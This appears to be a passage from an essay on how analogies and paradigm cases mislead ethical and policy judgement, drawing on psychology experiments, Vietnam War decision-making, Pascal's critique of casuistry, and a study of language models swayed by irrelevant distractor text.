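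Random weights did about as well, though, so the improvement seems to have come more from the formula's consistency than from the judges' knowledge of how much each variable counts. In one apparent exception, 43 loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, while the formulas fitted to their answers were right 72% of the time. Lewis Goldberg then noticed that a few firms had extreme financial ratios. After he rescaled the ratios to reduce this skew, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they came from. Ethical stakes are probably at least as skewed, since a clinic has many small billing errors and very few fatal doses. Anyone who fits weights to nurses' ratings would have to deal with this skew first, or the rare grave cases could distort the formula.

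An agent that works alone could sensibly look for the gravest paradigms first, then adjust for numbers and probabilities, and finally add up what is left using several plausible sets of weights. In the clinic, the overdose would go to the doctor at once. The disclosure would rank above the single billing mistake unless the weight on money exceeded half the weight on health plus twice the weight on privacy (m > h/2 + 2p), and hardly anyone would defend such weights. The order of the week of nausea and the email about depression would depend on the weights, so the agent could then report that it can't rank them and let the doctor choose.

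## How analogies mislead

An agent that looks for the gravest paradigm first may still not find it, since people often recall the wrong case. Even when they have the right one, they may describe it badly, apply parts of it that don't fit, or move from case to case until they forget where they started.

### Recalling the case that looks similar

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave University of Michigan students a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine only there. Without help, 8% of students thought of this.

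The psychologists also wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads to it. He splits his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads. In one experiment, students memorized this story and two irrelevant ones before they saw the puzzle. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution, compared with only 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Two of those 3 said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well.

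Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the experiment and found that students without a hint did no better than students who had never read the story. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who knew of no link between two tasks sometimes still used analogous cues to solve problems they had earlier failed to solve. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), this happens much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

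Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, studied what comes to mind instead. In one of their stories, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. She gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The researchers wrote four new versions of each story:

- One keeps both the kind of character and the plot, with an eagle and a sportsman.
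- An analogy keeps only the plot. A country that makes clever computers survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells computers to the attacker and wins a promise of peace.
- A surface match keeps only the characters. An eagle gives a sportsman her feathers in return for a promise, and he later shoots her with a bolt that carries them.
- The last version keeps neither, apart from individual events such as an attack or a gift.

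In the second experiment, 36 students read 20 stories mixed with 12 others. A week later they read one new version of each of the 20 and wrote down any earlier story it brought to mind. Other students rated each pair of old and new stories for similarity and for soundness, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other.

| New version keeps | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) | Old story recalled |
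|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 4.4 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Plot only | 4.2 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Characters only | 2.7 | 3.4 | 53% |
| Neither | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9% |

A shared plot made two stories a sound match but had almost no effect on whether anyone remembered the matching story. The story that Karla's most easily brings to mind has the opposite lesson about generosity. In a further experiment, people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their plots. They had therefore taken in the plots when they read the stories, but could not use them to search their memories.

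Gentner and colleagues describe a study in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often began by recalling problems that only looked similar, but the experts were quicker to reject them.

This matters less in familiar settings. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) point out that many remindings are "simply mundane", as when one bicycle reminds someone of another, and in those cases the two things are alike in both appearance and structure. But a hospital consultant who hears about a tuberculosis patient wandering the corridors may recall the last patient who wandered, a confused man looking for the canteen. She may not think of the gas leak, which is a much better guide to the danger, because it happened in a boiler room and involved no patient.

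Requiring people to consult a written library of cases could help, since a vague hint raised the success rate from 20% to 92%. But that hint pointed to only three stories, which students could try in turn. Nobody can do that with thousands of cases, so a large library needs an index based on structure, with headings such as "a danger that spreads to people who don't know about it". There is some evidence that people can learn to search this way. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, report that abstracting what analogous cases have in common helps people retrieve past events by their structure.

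### Choosing and describing the paradigm

A person who knows several relevant cases still has to pick one. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued in 1994 that bias can enter when someone describes a case, frames it, selects a paradigm for it or compares the two. People rely on general views to decide which features are relevant, and some of those views are prejudiced or reflect only one of several reasonable perspectives.

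Strong's case of a newborn girl with trisomy 18 shows how much the choice of paradigm case can matter. In 1982, doctors in Bloomington, Indiana, let a baby boy with Down's syndrome die after his parents refused an operation on his oesophagus, and his death caused a national outcry. Anyone who starts from that case will probably see the girl as another disabled child whom adults are about to abandon, while someone who starts from anencephaly will see her as a dying infant whom surgery cannot help.

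The way a case is described can settle which paradigm it seems to match before anyone compares them. In 1988, an American medical journal printed an anonymous young doctor's account of giving a lethal dose of morphine to Debbie, a 20-year-old who was dying of cancer. All she had said to him was that she wanted to get this over with. A casuist could summarize the case as a doctor who ends a dying woman's agony at her request, or as a doctor who kills a stranger in the middle of the night on the strength of one ambiguous remark. Each summary fits the doctor's own account but suggests a different paradigm.

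Strong replies that the common objections to casuistry, including the charge that its conclusions change with the choice of paradigm, all fail against a method that compares each case with two or more paradigms. Two paradigms are certainly better than one, because the casuist must then explain why the girl is closer to one infant than to the other.

But someone still has to choose the two paradigms, and that choice can change the result. Suppose the cases lie on a scale from 0 to 10, with paradigms at 0 and 10 and the disputed case at 4, closer to the lower paradigm. If a colleague replaces the paradigm at 10 with an equally well-accepted one at 7, the disputed case is now closer to the upper paradigm, although nothing about it has changed. In Strong's comparison, the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome is the paradigm at the far end. Replacing him with a child with Down's syndrome would weaken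 Strong's conclusion because that child would be closer to the girl in mental capacity, though his better chance of survival would still distinguish him from her.

The same problem appears when a committee judges stakes against only two paradigm cases, one trivial and one catastrophic. Nearly all cases are far from catastrophic, so they will look trivial. Adding paradigms of intermediate stakes would help more than adding a second catastrophe.

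### Carrying over more than fits

A case can suggest bad ideas as easily as good ones. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students invented their own plans for the general before they tackled the tumour. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another, 10 then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with only 3 of the other 21 students. That would not work, because the rays would damage the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students were told to list even ideas they might later reject, so some may have seen the flaw, but the general's plan had still led them to the idea.

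The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied a much more harmful example in *Analogies at War* (1992), a book on how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam. He argues that policymakers use historical analogies for six tasks: defining the situation, assessing the stakes, suggesting a response, predicting whether it will work, judging whether it is right, and warning of its dangers.

At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year Europe was at war. In 1950, North Korea invaded the South, and an American-led force drove the invaders back. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers in 1965 remembered both events. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, had overseen East Asian affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began.

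Analogies with Munich and Korea made the stakes in South Vietnam, a small, poor country far from the United States, look larger. The Munich analogy made losing the country look like the first step towards a world war. Henry Cabot Lodge, soon to return to Saigon as ambassador, told a White House meeting in July 1965 that a third world war was more likely if the United States stayed out, and he compared his colleagues' doubts with the inaction at Munich. The Korean analogy made a conflict among the Vietnamese look like an invasion sponsored by Moscow and Beijing, so America's promises to all its allies seemed to depend on the result.

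Munich was a guide to the stakes in Vietnam only if Vietnam shared what made the stakes so high in 1938, presumably a powerful state with the means and the intention to conquer one neighbour after another. The main thing Johnson needed to find out was whether North Vietnam or its backers fitted this description, but comparing Vietnam with Munich meant assuming that they did.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, challenged the comparison between Vietnam and Korea in a 1964 memorandum that listed differences between the two wars. South Korea had a stable government, for example, and the United Nations had authorized its defence against an open invasion. Ball preferred to compare the American position with that of the French, whom the Vietnamese had defeated at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. This was a good analogy for predicting whether the United States could win, but it had little bearing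 on what the country would lose by leaving. An official could therefore accept it and still think the stakes were as high as at Munich. A rival analogy for judging the stakes would have been France's withdrawal from Algeria in 1962, which gave up territory that France had regarded as its own but did not lead to a wider war.

Historians disagree about how much the analogies mattered. Sceptics suspect that leaders choose a policy first and look for a suitable precedent afterwards. Khong replies that Korea explains the kind of war Johnson chose. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, and Johnson escalated gradually, in part to avoid provoking it again. That is good evidence that Korea influenced how he fought, but weaker evidence that it set his view of the stakes. In *Choosing War* (1999), Fredrik Logevall gives more weight to Johnson's fear for his own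 credibility and his party's.

They also dispute whether the stakes were lower than Johnson thought. Communists took power in Laos and Cambodia in 1975, but not in Thailand or Malaysia, and no world war followed. Michael Lind nevertheless argues in *Vietnam: The Necessary War* (1999) that America's standing in the Cold War depended on fighting. Anyone who agrees with him may think Johnson's estimate of the stakes was roughly right, even though the analogy was a poor reason for it.

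### The same kind of case, a thousand times larger

An analogy can be sound in Gentner and colleagues' sense and still be almost no guide to scale. A clerk who exposes one patient's records does the same thing as a clerk who exposes a million patients' records, so the two stories match perfectly in plot. A closer match makes the difference in number easier to overlook.

Suppose a hospital's reference case for privacy breaches is a nurse faxing one patient's test result to his employer. A technician then leaves 5,000 results on a server without a password. If there is a 2% chance that someone copies them all, the expected number of disclosures is 5,000 × 0.02 = 100. If the server is hard to find and the chance is 1 in 50,000, the expected number is 0.1. Both versions resemble the fax equally well, but if stakes rise in proportion to the number of people and the probability, the first has a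 thousand times as much at stake.

MoralDM had this blind spot too, because its magnitude test compared amounts only within a case. The remedy is to use the reference case for severity alone, then adjust for the rest:

stakes of new case ≈ stakes of reference case × (n₂ / n₁) × (p₂ / p₁),

where n is the number of people each case would affect, p is the probability of the harm, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the reference case and the new one. People who deny that many small harms add up to a large one will reject the first ratio in some cases. They can still record the numbers, so that they leave them out on purpose.

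### The order of the cases

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training protects people from being swayed by the order in which they read cases. They gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike.

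The order of the cases shifted the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they accepted afterwards, so they could not use those principles to correct their judgements. In a second study, published in 2015, order mattered just as much for philosophers who said they were experts on such cases or already had a stable opinion about them.

These examples were verdicts, but the Texas jurors who awarded more for an injury after reading about a fraud were judging something closer to stakes. The simplest remedy is to make the comparison in both orders and see whether the answer changes. A program can do this easily. People find it much harder because they cannot forget the case they saw first. A committee would do better to show half its members one order and half the other, then compare the results.

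### Drifting from the paradigm

Pascal's seventh *Provincial Letter* follows a chain of cases to an absurd conclusion. Nearly everyone agrees that a man may kill an attacker to save his own life. Some casuists argued that a gentleman may also kill to save his honour, because he values it as highly as his life. By this reasoning, he may kill to prevent a slap, because a slap would dishonour him. It then seems only slightly different to kill a thief to keep one's property. Pascal quotes the Jesuit Luis de Molina as unwilling to condemn a man who kills to keep something worth a gold coin or less.

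Pascal was a hostile reader and picked the worst passages he could find. In *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Jonsen and Toulmin think that he exposed misuse of the method rather than a fault in it. But the danger was real. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI formally condemned the view that a man may ordinarily kill a thief to save one gold coin.

Even when each step in a chain of analogies rests on a real likeness, small differences in stakes multiply along the chain, and so do honest mistakes. Suppose a person misjudges the ratio of stakes between neighbouring cases by a factor of 1.2 each time. If the mistakes are as likely to be too high as too low, they partly cancel, and the typical error after ten steps is a factor of about 1.8. If they are all in the same direction, the error is a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. A casuist who wants to excuse a powerful client, as Pascal accused the Jesuits of doing,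 will tend to err in the same direction every time.

The remedy is to compare the last case directly with the first. Hardly anyone will then think killing to save a coin is as justified as killing to save a life. Not every long chain is a mistake, though. The Paris theologians who reasoned from a ship's captain to an insurer also ended up far from the old ruling, but most people who see where they started and finished would be happy with the result.

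### When no paradigm fits

Even a careful reasoner with a sound set of paradigm cases will meet situations that none of them fit. *The Return of Casuistry* discusses a case about HIV testing, which was new because a positive result warned of a crisis that might be ten or even fifteen years away, rather than a present illness. The article treats the case as a forerunner of genetic screening, which would tell people more about their physical and psychological future than they had ever known.

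A doctor who compared the first HIV tests with other blood tests would have badly underestimated what they meant to a patient. The procedure was familiar, but a person who felt well could now learn that he might die young, and his employer might learn it too.

Searching for the nearest case can mislead because the search always finds one, however distant. A program that retrieves the 15 most similar precedents will return 15 even if none is relevant. It could instead require a minimum similarity, as MoralDM did, and refer the case to a person when no precedent meets it. But that would not have flagged the HIV test, which very closely resembled other blood tests in every feature anyone had thought to record.

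It may be more useful to compare a new situation part by part. Someone assessing an HIV test could judge the risk of the needle from other blood tests, and the weight of the news from cases in which doctors told healthy people that they might have inherited a fatal disease. They would still have to notice that the news was a separate part. Until it finds a suitable paradigm, an agent has good reason to avoid steps it cannot undo.

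### Irrelevant text and language models

Irrelevant text can also change how a language model judges a case. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took their idea from experiments in which people were more helpful near a pleasant smell and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They collected 30 short passages and 30 pictures, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one unpleasant passage, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

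In the main experiment, the researchers placed each passage before a moral choice and joined the two with the word "Later". They used 687 clear-cut choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 harder ones. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers ran every choice with the options in both orders. They then calculated

p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break)),

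where p(follow) is the probability that the model picks the action that follows a common moral rule, such as "do not kill", and p(break) is the probability that it picks the one that breaks the rule. The table gives the averages for the clear-cut choices.

| Model | No passage | Neutral passage | Unpleasant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
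| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's 30-point fall is the most striking result, but about 20 of those points came from adding any passage at all, even one about brushing one's hair. Qwen's fall is better evidence that the unpleasantness itself matters, because neutral passages did not lower its score. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four, lost only one point. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best may be affected even less. Pictures had much weaker effects, about one or two points.

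When the models judged other people's behaviour, unpleasant passages often made them harsher. Qwen's probability of calling an everyday act wrong rose from 12% with no passage to 17% after a neutral one and 33% after an unpleasant one. The pattern was less regular for longer stories from Reddit, in which people ask whether they have behaved badly. Shaw and colleagues emphasize that models more often blamed everyone involved. But Qwen also became more likely to side with the person telling the story, going from 47% with no passage to 73% after a neutral one and 79% after an unpleasant one. So irrelevant text can change a model's judgement in a direction that is hard to predict.

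The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context, and they conclude that this does not work consistently. It worked well for Qwen, whose loss on the clear-cut choices shrank from 12 points to 2, but Llama's loss grew slightly. Letting Qwen reason before it answered also helped. On a sample of 50 choices with unpleasant passages, it followed the rule 98% of the time with reasoning and 88% without. Even with reasoning, it sometimes treated the passage as relevant. In one case it reasoned that an untidy roommate from the passage might have put the user in a bad mood.

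None of these tests involved rating how much was at stake. They still matter for anyone who gives a model reference cases, because each retrieved case adds text to the prompt, much of it irrelevant to the new situation. A precedent about a filthy ward might lead the model to rate an unrelated billing mistake as more serious. Developers could test for this by cutting each stored case down to its relevant facts and checking whether the model's ratings change.

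### Checks, and the evidence for them

Using several paradigms is the easiest check to recommend, and it limits the influence of any one badly chosen case. Mock jurors who saw four similar awards agreed more than jurors who saw none, though they weren't necessarily more accurate. If the paradigms share a fault, using several won't correct it. Munich and Korea, for example, both pushed Johnson's advisers in the same direction.

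A second case helps more if it supports the opposite conclusion, partly because people who have a good analogy think of fewer alternatives. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students who had read about the general and knew that his story might help proposed an average of 1.2 solutions to the tumour problem besides the intended one. Students who had read no story proposed 2.1. Of those without a story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read about the general. This did no harm because the general's method was the right one, but a misleading analogy would presumably also keep people from thinking of better ideas.

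Telling people to think of alternatives is not enough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the dilemma and different ways of describing it. The order of the cases affected these participants as much as it affected the rest. People probably need to be shown a specific rival case, such as the withdrawal from Algeria.

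Listing the differences before the likenesses is meant to prevent people from noticing only what fits. *Thinking in Time* (1986), a guide for officials by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, recommends writing down both before relying on a historical analogy. Nobody seems to have tested whether the order of the two lists matters. The closest evidence comes from a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, in which people with firm views on the death penalty evaluated research on whether it deters murder. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced their bias, but asking them to be fair and unbiased did not. A specific question about the opposite seems to work better than a general appeal to be careful, and listing differences is a way of asking that sort of question.

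The evidence for comparing magnitudes separately is stronger, though it also comes from related tasks. The doctors in Dawes's review gave useful ratings of a biopsy's individual features but combined them badly, and the Texas jurors agreed much more about severity than about dollar amounts. Both results suggest asking people to judge each part separately and using a formula to combine their judgments.

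The consultant could apply all four checks to her wandering patient in a few minutes. She compares him with the gas leak and, as a rival analogy, with the confused man looking for the canteen. Then she lists the differences. A gas explosion would hurt many people at once, while tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can often treat it, though drug-resistant cases are harder. The confused man put nobody else in danger, so she stops using him as a guide to the stakes. Next she estimates the numbers. If the leak had a 1% chance of killing 50 people, the expected number of deaths was 0.5. If the patient has a 10% chance of infecting one person tonight, and 20% of such infections are fatal, the expected number is 0.02. By this estimate he is one twenty-fifth as dangerous as the gas leak he first reminded her of, but she would still see him before the doctor who plans to lie.
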